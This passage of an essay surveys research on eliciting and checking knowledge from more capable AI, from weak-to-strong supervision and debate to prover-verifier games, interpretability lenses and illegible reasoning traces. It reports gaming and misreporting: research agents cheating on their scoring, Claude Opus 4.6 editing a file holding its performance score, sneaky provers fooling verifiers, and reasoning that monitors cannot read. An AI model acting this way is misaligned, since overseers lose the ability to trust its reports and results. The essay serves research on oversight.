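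Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, even though all were trained to match it. This is encouraging, but Burns and colleagues gave a good reason not to expect the same result when people are the supervisors. Their students had not learned to imitate small language models before the experiment, but a future system that has read an enormous amount of human writing may be very good at predicting people's errors, and so could easily reproduce them.

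The students had probably seen many of the tasks, or similar ones, in their original training text, so the small model's labels may only have brought out knowledge that people had already written down. To test this, the researchers used AlexNet, an old image classifier, to supervise newer image models that had learned from unlabeled pictures. Those students also did much better than their supervisor. An oracle's most valuable knowledge might still be harder to bring out, because no human text would contain it.

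### Why some weak supervisors are better than others

A student that gets 60% right can learn from a supervisor that gets 70% right and end up at 75%. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* suggests that this is possible because the student learns some of what the supervisor knows from its labels and keeps knowledge that the supervisor lacks. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) adds that the best supervisor depends on the student, because a student inherits only some kinds of error. The paper also proves, for a simple mathematical kind of student, that weighting several supervisors by their own errors can do arbitrarily worse, in relative terms, than the best weighting.

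People often make the same kind of mistake repeatedly, and a student could easily learn to copy it. Scattered mistakes are harder to reproduce, so a student might learn more from a supervisor who gets 70% of labels right and makes scattered mistakes than from one who gets 80% right but always falls for the same trick.

Later work has not removed the need for good labels. EleutherAI tried several changes to the training, and only the reward for confidence showed possible signs of helping consistently. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that students with weak supervisors still perform worse than models trained on correct answers, and that confidently wrong labels can disrupt learning entirely when the student moves to a different kind of question.

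*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) examined reinforcement learning with few examples, noisy rewards or rewards that don't rely on correct answers. Some models quickly reached high rewards by memorising. They gave correct answers that their written reasoning didn't support, which a person checking only the final answers during training would have missed. Training these models first on worked reasoning restored their ability to handle new problems.

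### Giving the problem to machines

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the problem of weak supervision to nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days adjusting existing methods for a chat-preference task, and their best method recovered 23% of the gap. The agents worked for another five days, 800 hours in total, and recovered 97%.

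The agents never saw the correct answers, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked, and a computer scored each attempt against those answers. People training an oracle on questions beyond human reach would have no such scores.

The agents' methods also didn't always work in other settings. The best one recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in programming, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The second best recovered 75% in mathematics but worsened results in programming. When the researchers tried one of the agents' leading ideas on a larger Claude model with Anthropic's own training system, they found no clear improvement.

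Some agents cheated. On the mathematics task, one found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, without using the weak supervisor. On the programming task, another ran the code it was supposed to judge to see whether it worked. The researchers detected the cheating and disqualified the results.

The researchers describe one of the agents' ideas, called Overlap Density, as alien. It keeps the half of the training examples whose labels best fit how the strong model already groups similar examples. People might not have thought of this, but they can understand it. Anthropic warns that later ideas could be much harder to verify and might amount to an "alien science".

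### Reading knowledge from a model's internals

Another approach is to use a probe, which reads the numbers inside a model to tell whether a statement is true. The experiment with "quirky" models, which gave wrong answers when "Bob" appeared in the prompt, tested how well this works. The researchers scored a probe by how often it ranked a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe scores 100%, and guessing scores 50%.

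*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* reports that the best probe recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts. If the score were 90% when a model answered truthfully and 10% when it didn't, recovering 89% of that gap would raise the score from 10% to about 81%. On questions harder than those used to fit the probe, the best method recovered 75%. The lower figure is more relevant to oracles, because people would have to fit the probe on questions they could answer and use it on questions they couldn't.

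Some researchers try to avoid labels. In a method called Contrast-Consistent Search, they give a model the same statement twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", then look for a simple formula that gives the two versions confident and opposite scores. Truth has this property, since a statement and its denial can't both be true. But so does "what the average voter believes", so the formula may pick out something other than truth.

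Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, instead let a model label a whole set of examples so that the labels made sense together. They gave each possible set of labels a score:

score = α × (sum of log P(label | all the other labels)) − number of contradictions

The first term measures how well the model can predict each label from the rest, and α sets how much this counts. Suppose the examples are worked solutions to sums. If the labels mark exactly the correct solutions as true, a model that sees most of the labels can work out what the solutions marked true have in common and predict the other labels. It couldn't do this if the labels were random. The second term counts contradictions, such as marking two different answers to one sum as true. A program searches for a set of labels with a high score, and the researchers then train the model on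 those labels.

Models trained this way did as well as models trained on correct answers, both on school mathematics and on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. A model that repeated those misconceptions would have done badly on TruthfulQA, so this is some evidence against the human simulator. However, corrections of many common misconceptions are easy to find in human writing.

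The researchers also tried a task at which models are much better than people: guessing which of two blog posts a man had written. Five people got about 60% right. The model got 80% right without any human labels, the same as it did with correct labels. This is close to what people would want from an oracle, but the researchers could confirm the model's accuracy only because the bloggers had stated their gender.

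The method can't find a distinction that nothing leads the model to make. The researchers made up a rule that a poem is better if it mentions the sun, and asked the model only which of two poems was better. The results were no better than chance. People who want an oracle to use a concept in an unusual way will have to explain it or give examples.

### When something stands out more than the truth

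Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) that earlier tests were too easy. In most of them, no feature of the examples stood out to the model more than truth. The examples were also balanced between true and false, and the model could answer every question.

They built tests without these advantages. In one, a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, to a mathematics problem. In another, the task was to identify the true statements among political claims that a fact-checking website had rated. The methods tried included some that used no labels and some that relied on correct labels for much easier questions. Most sorted the claims by political leaning rather than truth, because political leaning was more prominent inside the model.

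The researchers also tried training sets in which 99% or all of the computer commands were safe, as might happen when people are looking for a rare attack. They mixed mathematics problems with political opinions to see whether a method would give confident predictions about the mathematics and uncertain ones about the opinions. No method did reliably well on any of the three challenges. Combining several predictors, or adding labels from easier questions, helped only partly.

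These failures are especially worrying for oracles because, on questions nobody can answer, people couldn't tell whether a probe had found truth or some other feature, such as whether the answer agrees with the person asking or sounds like an expert. Those other features may be more prominent in a model than truth. The experiments used models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, so they don't show whether truth is easier to find in the largest current systems.

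Other researchers have trained models to describe in words the numbers inside a network. LatentQA and Activation Oracles use a separate decoder. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead describes training a second personality inside the model itself, where it can use the model's internal states. People would still need questions with known answers to find out whether the descriptions from the decoder or the second personality were true.

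### Debate with human and machine judges

Theorems show that debate can help a weak judge if the debaters play perfectly and the judge makes the final small decisions correctly. Trials with real judges have had mixed results. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people answer hard questions about long passages under time pressure. Participants were no more accurate when they read a debate between two other people.

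Julian Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023. Their human debaters had read a story that the judge couldn't see, and could show the judge quotations from it. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. But the trial didn't compare debate with a judge working alone.

Akbir Khan and colleagues made the comparison with unaided judges in 2024, using language models as debaters. The judges again couldn't read the stories.

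| Judge | Correct without help | Correct after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 88% |
| Weaker language models | 48% | 76% |

Debate removed about 70% of the people's errors. The researchers trained the debaters only to be persuasive, without telling them which answers were right, so the method could in principle be used on questions whose answers nobody knows.

However, the debaters' main advantage was that they had read the story. If one claims that the captain survived, the other can quote the sentence in which he drowns, and anyone can understand it. An oracle would know things that people couldn't check by reading one sentence. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested model judges on a wider range of tasks. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser, but they clearly did better than judges answering alone only when the debaters could see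 a text the judge couldn't. On other tasks, including mathematics, the results were mixed.

### Training on approval

People often train language models on human ratings, which reward a wrong answer if the rater believes it. Canavan and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues as evidence that this can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. People judged answers to questions about stories and to programming problems, with only a few minutes for each. After training on human approval, the model was no better at the tasks, but the share of its wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the story questions and 18 on the programming problems.

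Machine judges have the same weakness. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, rewarded a strong model only for convincing a weaker one that its solutions to school mathematics problems were right. With enough training, the strong model produced solutions that the judge rated highly, but it got fewer than 20% of the problems right. The researchers then added these misleading solutions to the judge's training data and started again. The judge generally became harder to fool, but people did not clearly get better at judging the solutions.

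The obvious alternative, rewarding the model only for correct answers, removes the reward for fooling people, but it also removes any incentive to write in a way they can follow.

### Correct solutions that people can't follow

Kirchner and colleagues tried this on the same kind of problem with a model from the GPT-4 family. They rewarded the model for correct final answers, which a program checked, but not for clear reasoning. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and they eventually became largely unintelligible.

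OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports experiments in which people had 45 seconds to judge whether each of a model's solutions was correct. In the main study, 75 people saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions and made nearly 16,000 judgements. They became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on. The decline was greatest on problems that the model couldn't solve reliably, where checking matters most. People made nearly twice as many errors on the highly trained model's solutions as on those of less trained models.

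This experiment shows that a model's reasoning can become alien to readers while its answers remain correct and use only familiar concepts. The problems were about things like the price of paint, and the readers could have solved them on their own in a few minutes. Their only disadvantage was the time limit. The experiment therefore suggests that bad writing slows checking, but it doesn't show what happens when a problem is too hard for readers to solve with any amount of time.

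### The training game

To keep the solutions legible, Kirchner and colleagues turned training into a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. They trained the prover to write solutions that the verifier would accept, correct ones in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role.

In each round, the researchers first trained the verifier on solutions from earlier rounds to tell correct ones from wrong ones. They then trained the prover in both roles against that verifier. If the sneaky prover found a trick that fooled the verifier, the verifier's next training set included examples of it, and the prover had to find a new trick.

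The reward depended on how convincing the verifier found a solution compared with the prover's other solutions to the same problem. Suppose four solutions get these scores, with the average set to zero:

| Solution | Verifier's score | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Wrong but plausible | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Correct but confusing | −1 | −1 | −1 |
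| Wrong and confusing | −2 | −1 | −1 |

A helpful prover gets the same penalty for a correct but confusing solution as for a wrong and confusing one. This encourages clear writing, but it may also lead the prover to abandon a powerful method that it can't explain to the verifier.

The sneaky prover's early solutions contained obvious nonsense, but its later errors were much subtler. In one later problem, two flatmates need to paint 1,150 square feet and split the cost equally. Each gallon covers 400 square feet and costs $50. The solution carefully adds up the rooms, then gives 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. It therefore has them buy four gallons and pay $100 each, when they need only three and should pay $75 each. The rest of the solution is reasonable. In a pilot study, people became worse at judging these solutions over the rounds, although the researchers warn that the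 study had design flaws.

The game worked only with the right difference in size between the two models. It succeeded when the verifier's initial training had used about a thousandth as much computation as the prover's. With a ten-thousandth, training in the game became unstable and the solutions degenerated. With equal amounts, the verifier did not become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict a verifier's mistakes when the two are alike.

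A reward that put correctness before persuasion also worked less well. The helpful and sneaky provers developed distinct styles, so the verifier could score well by recognising these without checking the mathematics.

### What legibility cost

By the end of the game, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as they could judge those of the original model, which had learned from mathematics written by people. The human judges hadn't taken part in the training, so a small model was a useful substitute for them. The prover had also become substantially more accurate than the original model.

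But its accuracy was about 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness. OpenAI describes this as keeping half of the improvement from training for correctness alone. Researchers call the loss a legibility tax. Someone who wanted only the final answers, and could check them with a calculator, would have no reason to accept the lower accuracy.

This is the clearest experimental evidence for a tradeoff between finding answers and explaining them, but it doesn't show that the tradeoff is unavoidable. The prover had to use the same text to work out an answer and to explain it, and Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overestimated the tradeoff for this reason. They suggest having one model find the answer and another turn its work into something people can check.

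### Separating the solver from the translator

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried this division of labour. They trained a solver only to get the right answer and then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, rewrote the solver's work for a small verifier. In its faithful role, the translator had to keep the solver's final answer. In its sneaky role, it received the right answer and had to argue for a wrong one.

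They tested the models on 1,024 school mathematics problems:

| System | Correct final answers |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One model that solves and explains | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so adding it barely reduced accuracy. The comparison with the single model is less convincing, because the solver could reason at length before answering while the single model had to write its proof straight away. Kim and Lee accept that this may have been another main cause of the single model's low score. All three models in the system were very small by current standards, with 7 billion parameters each for the solver and translator and 1.5 billion for the verifier.

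They also didn't test the translations on human readers. In the samples they looked at, the translations became shorter and better organised, but this doesn't show that people could use them to tell right answers from wrong ones. So we know that the method avoids the loss of accuracy, but not how much it improves legibility.

Whether a translation keeps the final answer is also a weak test of its faithfulness. If the solver reaches 75 by a valid calculation and the translator reaches 75 through two mistakes that cancel out, the translation counts as faithful. In both games, the programs that calculated the rewards checked whether the final answer was correct, not whether each step followed from the last. A verifier could even do perfectly by solving the problem itself and ignoring the explanation. With a real oracle, the verifier couldn't solve the problem itself, and a wrong explanation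 could mislead anyone who tried to apply it to a new case.

Even a valid explanation might not describe how the solver found the answer. A reader therefore couldn't use it to tell whether the solver had used a trick that will fail next time or had a reason it didn't disclose.

The solver also got 43% of the test problems wrong, and a faithful translator had to present those wrong answers too. Kim and Lee's reward discouraged the translator from making them convincing, but calculating the reward required knowing which answers were wrong. On questions that nobody can answer, trainers couldn't teach the translator when to sound doubtful.

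## Observations of how language models represent and reason

A clear explanation may have little to do with how a machine found its answer. Researchers can also look inside the network, but that helps only if they recognise the concepts it uses.

Chris Olah, who studies the insides of neural networks, conjectured that the concepts these networks use would become easier to recognise as models improved, and then harder. Evan Hubinger described this in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019), but warned that the account was his own interpretation of what Olah believed.

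The simplest models are easy to interpret. In a formula that predicts the price of a house from its floor area and age, anyone can see what each number does. Somewhat larger models are harder to interpret because, in Olah's view, they are too small to express the concepts they need and use confused ones instead. He thought better models have clearer concepts, and gave the example of InceptionV1, an image classifier that was easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. He expected models to keep getting easier to interpret until they reached about human level, after which their concepts would still be clear but "quite alien".

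Olah also hoped that people might use a network as a microscope instead of an oracle, studying what it had learned about the world and drawing their own conclusions. Alien concepts would be a bigger problem for this use than for an oracle. Someone who asks an oracle for the factors of a number can check the answer by multiplying them, but someone using a network as a microscope has to understand what it has learned. Hubinger thought that people with AI assistants might still be able to do so.

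Two image classifiers are weak evidence for such a long curve. AlphaZero adds a little more evidence. As it improved, its internal numbers matched a human formula for chess threats more closely, then less closely. But many of its other matches with human concepts didn't decline this way.

### Whether networks come to agree

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They argued that networks converge on the same statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. If so, more capable models would represent the world more similarly to one another, though not necessarily more as people do.

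Researchers can compare two such networks by giving one of them 1,000 photographs and the other the captions, then checking whether both represent the same items as similar. For instance, they might list the ten photographs that the first network represents as most similar to a photograph of a lizard, and the ten captions that the second represents as most similar to the lizard's caption. They then count how many of the listed photographs have their captions on the second list. Other measures compare the whole arrangement of items at once.

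*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that large networks can look similar merely because they are large. Measures that compare the overall arrangement of items pick up chance matches between the numbers in two layers, which raise the score more as the layers get wider. On one common measure, centred kernel alignment, two layers of random numbers compared on 1,000 items score about 0.09 out of 1 if each layer has 100 numbers per item, and about 0.5 if each has 1,000. Chance affects measures of neighbour overlap much less, because two unrelated networks would share only about 1% of each item's ten nearest neighbours.

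Depth also inflates the scores. Researchers often don't know which layers correspond, so they compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers each allow 2,304, so a high score is more likely to occur by chance in the deeper pair.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the items. If the lizard's photograph is paired with the caption for a bus, and every other photograph with some other wrong caption, any remaining similarity must be due to chance. They shuffled the pairs many times and counted only the part of the real score that exceeded what shuffling usually produced. Where the original researchers had picked the best pair of layers, Gröger and colleagues also picked the best pair for each shuffle.

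After this correction, the trend towards the same overall arrangement largely disappeared. Networks still tended to have the same items as neighbours, and according to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), this agreement clearly increased with network size. But the distances between neighbours did not become more similar. Two networks might both place the lizard beside the frog and the snake, but differ in whether they place animals in general closer to plants or to vehicles. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) rank the possible kinds of agreement from weak to strong. They conclude that the evidence for the original hypothesis shows one of the weakest kinds, although the hypothesis claims the strongest.

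The remaining agreement may also come as much from people as from reality. Networks learn from data that people produced, since people take the photographs, write the captions and decide what is worth recording. A machine that learned only from physical measurements might well form a concept of liquids, but it would be less likely to form one of rudeness.

Agreement between machines also doesn't mean that people can understand them. Networks could share a concept that people lack, just as they share patterns in altered photographs that people can't see. Pierucci and colleagues mention a more hopeful proposal, the Universal Representation Hypothesis, which holds that features shared by independently trained networks are especially likely to match activity in human brains. Even if this is generally true, there may be exceptions, and these could include an oracle's most useful discoveries.

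### Concepts that a model can put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues report more direct evidence of human-like concepts. They looked inside Anthropic's Claude models for patterns that a model could put into words, whether or not it was about to do so.

At each position in a text, a language model keeps a long list of numbers, which its layers update in turn. The list in the last layer determines the next word. Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a small change to the list in an earlier layer would affect the last layer, both at that position and at later ones, and averaged the effects over 1,000 texts. The result for each layer is a table of numbers, J. They used it to score every word in the model's vocabulary:

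word scores = softmax(W · norm(J**h**))

Here **h** is the list in the earlier layer, and norm rescales the result. W is the model's own table for turning its last list into word scores, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The top words are those that **h** tends to make the model output, now or later, on average across texts. Without the averaging, the method would mix these up with words the model was about to output in one particular text. The method is called the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table of such effects.

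In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers asked a model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. A lens, which is a tool for reading the model's internal activity, showed "spider" partway through the calculation, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In another test, they replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" while the model answered questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. The same replacement changed all four answers to the correct ones for China, so the model must have been using one shared representation of the country.

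Patterns of this kind make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, and only a few dozen concepts are active at a time. When the researchers suppressed them, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step problems fell almost to zero. Its fluency suggests that they had not simply damaged the whole network.

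This is good evidence that a modern language model does much of its step-by-step reasoning with concepts close to human words, but weak evidence about how many alien concepts the model has, because the lens searches only for patterns that promote words. For an alien concept, it might show nothing useful or a few loosely related words. It also misses many ordinary concepts that take more than one entry in the model's vocabulary, and its results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers.

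A model can reach a conclusion that people have a name for through steps that they don't. When the model read the sequence of letters that describes a protein, the lens showed the protein's function. People understand that function, but knowing it doesn't tell them which features of the sequence the model recognised or whether they would have names for those features.

The lens might also help people find out whether an oracle is reporting what it has worked out. In a pre-release test, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that held the score. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model entered the false figures. The researchers could confirm what the word meant by checking the file. If the model were answering a question nobody else could answer, the same word would be a reason to suspect the answer but would not reveal the true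 one.

### A human-like character and the network behind it

Olah also helped develop the theory that a chatbot's assistant is a character the network has learned to simulate. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) says this character may be very human-like even if the network is not, much as an adult author can write a convincing child character.

Some of the evidence that language models play human-like characters comes from slips in which they write as if they were human. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Some effects of training are also easier to explain if training changes the character a model plays. A model trained to insert security flaws into code when nobody has asked for them can start to express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. This doesn't happen if the training requests openly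 ask for flawed code. The code is much the same in both cases, but a person who secretly sabotages a program is probably malicious, while a person who adds flaws on request may not be.

In one study, researchers found similar evidence inside a model. They identified a direction in its internal numbers that separates the Assistant from less assistant-like characters. The direction existed before developers trained the model to be an assistant, when it seems to have distinguished helpful, professional people from others.

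The models' strangest errors fit the theory less well. Some models have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that the equation was correct, answered that it was incorrect, then apologised and changed its answer. Marks and colleagues compare such cases to a story in which a character gives the wrong boiling point for water because the author doesn't know the right one. On this view, the errors occur because the network fails to produce the human-like character it was simulating.

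This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, since almost any odd mistake could be a failure of writing. Behaviour that serves some purpose of the network itself would be better evidence against the theory. In a test that comes closer to this, described by Marks and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a harmless probability problem and a request for help with poisoning a city's water, and had to continue the user's words. It wrote that the coin had come up heads, which meant the harmless task, 88% of the time, and tails 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the model before assistant training usually gave heads and tails about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences had somehow affected words that the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing. Marks and colleagues don't think such observations settle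 how much of a model's behaviour the character explains.

They also warn that the representations researchers have managed to interpret may make models look more human than they are, because representations learned from human text may be easier to interpret than those learned in later training.

Marks and colleagues' theory gives a reason to expect Olah's downturn in some subjects before others. They expect the theory to predict less well if developers train models for tasks no human character could do, such as reading raw data from industrial sensors or genomes. They noticed no such weakening during 2025, although developers greatly expanded this later training. But sensor and genome data are the kind of material from which an oracle might learn things people don't know.

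A human-like character could also be a drawback in an oracle. If a network contains knowledge that no person has, a faithful imitation of a well-informed person would leave that knowledge out. The human simulator would then result from the character the model adopts as well as from mistakes in its labels.

### Reasoning that becomes hard to read

Anyone can read a model's reasoning trace without special tools if the developer publishes it. But training that rewards only correct answers can make a model's writing hard to follow, as it did when OpenAI trained models to solve school mathematics problems.

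The Chinese company DeepSeek reported another example in January 2025. It trained a model, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it examples of written reasoning. The model became far better at mathematics, but its written reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For the next model, R1, DeepSeek started with readable examples and added a reward for keeping to one language, though this reward made the model slightly less accurate. Mixing languages is only a mild form of alien reasoning, because a reader who knows the languages can still follow the steps.

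Some later traces contain unintelligible passages. OpenAI and Apollo Research published traces from OpenAI's model o3 in which words such as "illusions" and "marinade" recur where they make no sense. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Arun Jose (2025) used an AI judge to look for meaningless text in the traces of many models. He found that several models produced unreadable passages and then gave clear answers.

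These unreadable passages could be a private shorthand, or leftovers from training that have no function. Jose found that accuracy dropped sharply when a model could use only the readable parts of its trace, which suggests that the rest was useful. But when he ran the same questions repeatedly, the less readable attempts were not more likely to be right. So there is no good evidence yet that a model gains anything by being unreadable.

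In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) measured whether a weaker model could use another model's reasoning trace. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models on competition mathematics, logic puzzles from law school admission tests, and the GPQA science questions. They showed two small language models the beginning of a trace and had them finish the problem, then repeated this with longer portions and averaged the results. If a small model was right 30% of the time after a quarter of the trace, 50% after half, 70% after three quarters and 90% after all of it, the trace would score about 60%.

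More accurate models tended to write less useful traces. The correlation between accuracy and usefulness was −0.39, or −0.37 after adjusting for trace length.

| Model | Accuracy | Rank for accuracy | Rank for usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 1 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 2 | 9 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 3 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 4 | 3 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 7 | 12 |
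| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 8 | 2 |

Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the most accurate models and wrote the most useful traces, so accuracy doesn't have to make reasoning harder to use. The two most accurate models both came from OpenAI, and their low usefulness scores may reflect how it trained them. Across all 12 models, the rank correlation between overall accuracy and usefulness is only about −0.17, which could easily be chance with so few models. The study shows that some accurate models write traces that help weaker readers very little, but it is poor evidence that more accurate models generally write less useful traces.

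Roytburg and colleagues also used small models as monitors to judge whether whole traces were correct. In mathematics, the more useful traces were also easier to judge. Each monitor received a score out of 1 that combined the share of wrong traces it caught with the share of the traces it flagged that were actually wrong. On naturally occurring mistakes, one monitor scored 0.80 with Kimi-K2-Thinking's traces and 0.47 with GPT-OSS-120B's.

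On the science questions, this advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for length. They suggest that the monitors lacked the necessary facts. A reader can check a line of algebra by redoing it, but can't check a claim about an enzyme that way, however clearly the trace explains what follows from it. An oracle that wrote out every step might still give scientific answers that people couldn't check.

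The weak readers in this study were language models, and people may find different things difficult. Longer traces helped the small models, for example, but they might exhaust a person. The study also left out the leading commercial models, because their developers release only summaries of the traces. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of one such model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor.

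### Reasoning without words

A model could also stop writing out its reasoning in words. When it writes a word from a vocabulary of 100,000, it passes at most about 17 bits to the next step. A list of 4,000 internal numbers, stored with 16 bits each, can hold 64,000 bits. Much of that capacity may be useless, but developers have an obvious reason to let models pass the numbers on directly, since each step could then receive more information.

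In 2024, researchers at Meta tested a method called Coconut, which feeds the numbers from a language model's last layer back into the model in place of a word. They found that these numbers could represent several possible next steps at once, so the model didn't have to commit to one early. In their tests on a small model, Coconut did better than written reasoning on a logic task that required a lot of searching, but worse on school mathematics.

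Models that write out their reasoning also do some of it without writing it down. Researchers told Claude to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence, and it wrote only the sentence. Anthropic reports that a lens, a tool for reading the model's internal activity, showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". In this case the unwritten steps were the ones a person would have taken, so reasoning that a model doesn't put into words can still resemble ours.

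That might change if developers trained a model to reason at length in numbers. At present, the model has learned mostly from human text and has to turn its conclusions back into words. If it took thousands of unwritten steps before doing so, its representations could gradually stop corresponding to words, and the lens would become less useful. Marks and colleagues are unsure what their theory predicts even for written traces. The trace should stay readable if the model treats it as the Assistant's thoughts, because the Assistant is a human-like character. But if the model uses the trace only to work out what the Assistant will say, the character gives it no reason to keep the trace readable.

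### Strengths and weaknesses in unfamiliar places

Olah conjectures that the turning point comes at about human level, but a model can be far above people in one subject and below them in another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that no single scale can rank people and machines. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments, and point out that there are countless goals and environments, with no neutral way to weigh them.

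A machine might score 90 for proving theorems and 40 for understanding photographs, while a person scores 50 and 95. The machine has the higher weighted average if theorems count double (about 73 to 65), but the person does if photographs count double (80 to about 57). Neither weighting is more correct. If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, there is no single moment when models pass human level, and their concepts could become alien in mathematics while still becoming clearer in another subject.

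Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and expect AI to remain "strange", sometimes showing superhuman insight and surprising errors in the same subject. They conclude that a bizarre mistake doesn't prove that a system lacks great ability, just as optical illusions don't prove that people can't see. They also conclude that a system's excellent results on one kind of task don't justify trusting it on another.

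In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses the same unevenness under a more common name. She writes that in people, one skill often predicts similar skills, but that this is not true of AI. One of her examples is a problem about a man who picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and, on Sunday, twice as many as on Friday. The answer is 190. Researchers at Apple added the irrelevant detail that five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average, and found that changes of this kind made all the models they tested perform substantially worse. The result shows that a good score on a standard test can hide a weakness that few people would expect. The researchers published it in 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, so current ones may not make the same mistake.

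Exams for people rely on the fact that certain abilities usually go together. A lawyer who passes the bar exam, for example, can probably also read a contract she has never seen. Abilities may go together in machines too, but researchers have to measure which ones do rather than assume the pattern is the same as in people.

An oracle's record can establish how reliable it is only on the kinds of questions people have tested. If it answers 300 randomly chosen chemistry questions correctly, people can be about 95% confident that it gets fewer than 1% of such questions wrong. This calculation puts no limit on its error rate in untested areas, or on chemistry questions much harder than any people could mark. There they would need to check the answer itself.

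A model can also be accurate for a reason that won't hold elsewhere. Mitchell describes a network that was very accurate at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones in photographs. It was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler, because doctors had more often placed rulers beside the malignant ones. It would have remained accurate in further tests on similar photographs. The researchers could recognise the problem once they saw it, because they knew what a ruler was and that it couldn't cause cancer. If the network had relied on a pattern people had no concept for, it would have been much harder to tell whether the pattern was a real sign of disease or a product of how the photographs were taken.

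## The record of machine answers in mathematics and science

Machines have answered some questions that people had tried and failed to answer, and each time people had to decide whether to believe the answer. The first famous case was the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two countries sharing a border have the same colour. Mathematicians had suspected this since 1852. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer.

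### A proof too long to read

Appel and Haken listed well over a thousand small arrangements of countries and showed that a smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of them. They then used a computer to show that any map that needed five colours and contained one of these arrangements could be replaced by a smaller map that also needed five. So there can be no smallest map that needs five colours, and therefore no map needs five colours.

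Anyone can follow this outline, but the computer took more than a thousand hours to check the arrangements, and nobody could repeat that check by hand.

In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko (1979) objected that mathematicians had always been able to survey a proof, meaning read it through and check it. He imagined Martian mathematicians whose greatest genius, Simon, proves many theorems with proofs the others can follow. Simon then starts announcing results whose proofs he says are too long for anyone else to read. The Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a proof.

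Tymoczko thought that appealing to a computer had the same form as appealing to Simon, except that people had good evidence that computers were reliable. He didn't doubt the four-colour theorem, but he thought people knew it partly from experience, as they know the result of an experiment.

Some human proofs are just as hard to survey. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a central result in algebra, fills more than 10,000 pages written by about a hundred mathematicians. Human checkers also miss mistakes. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and Percy Heawood found the mistake in it eleven years later.

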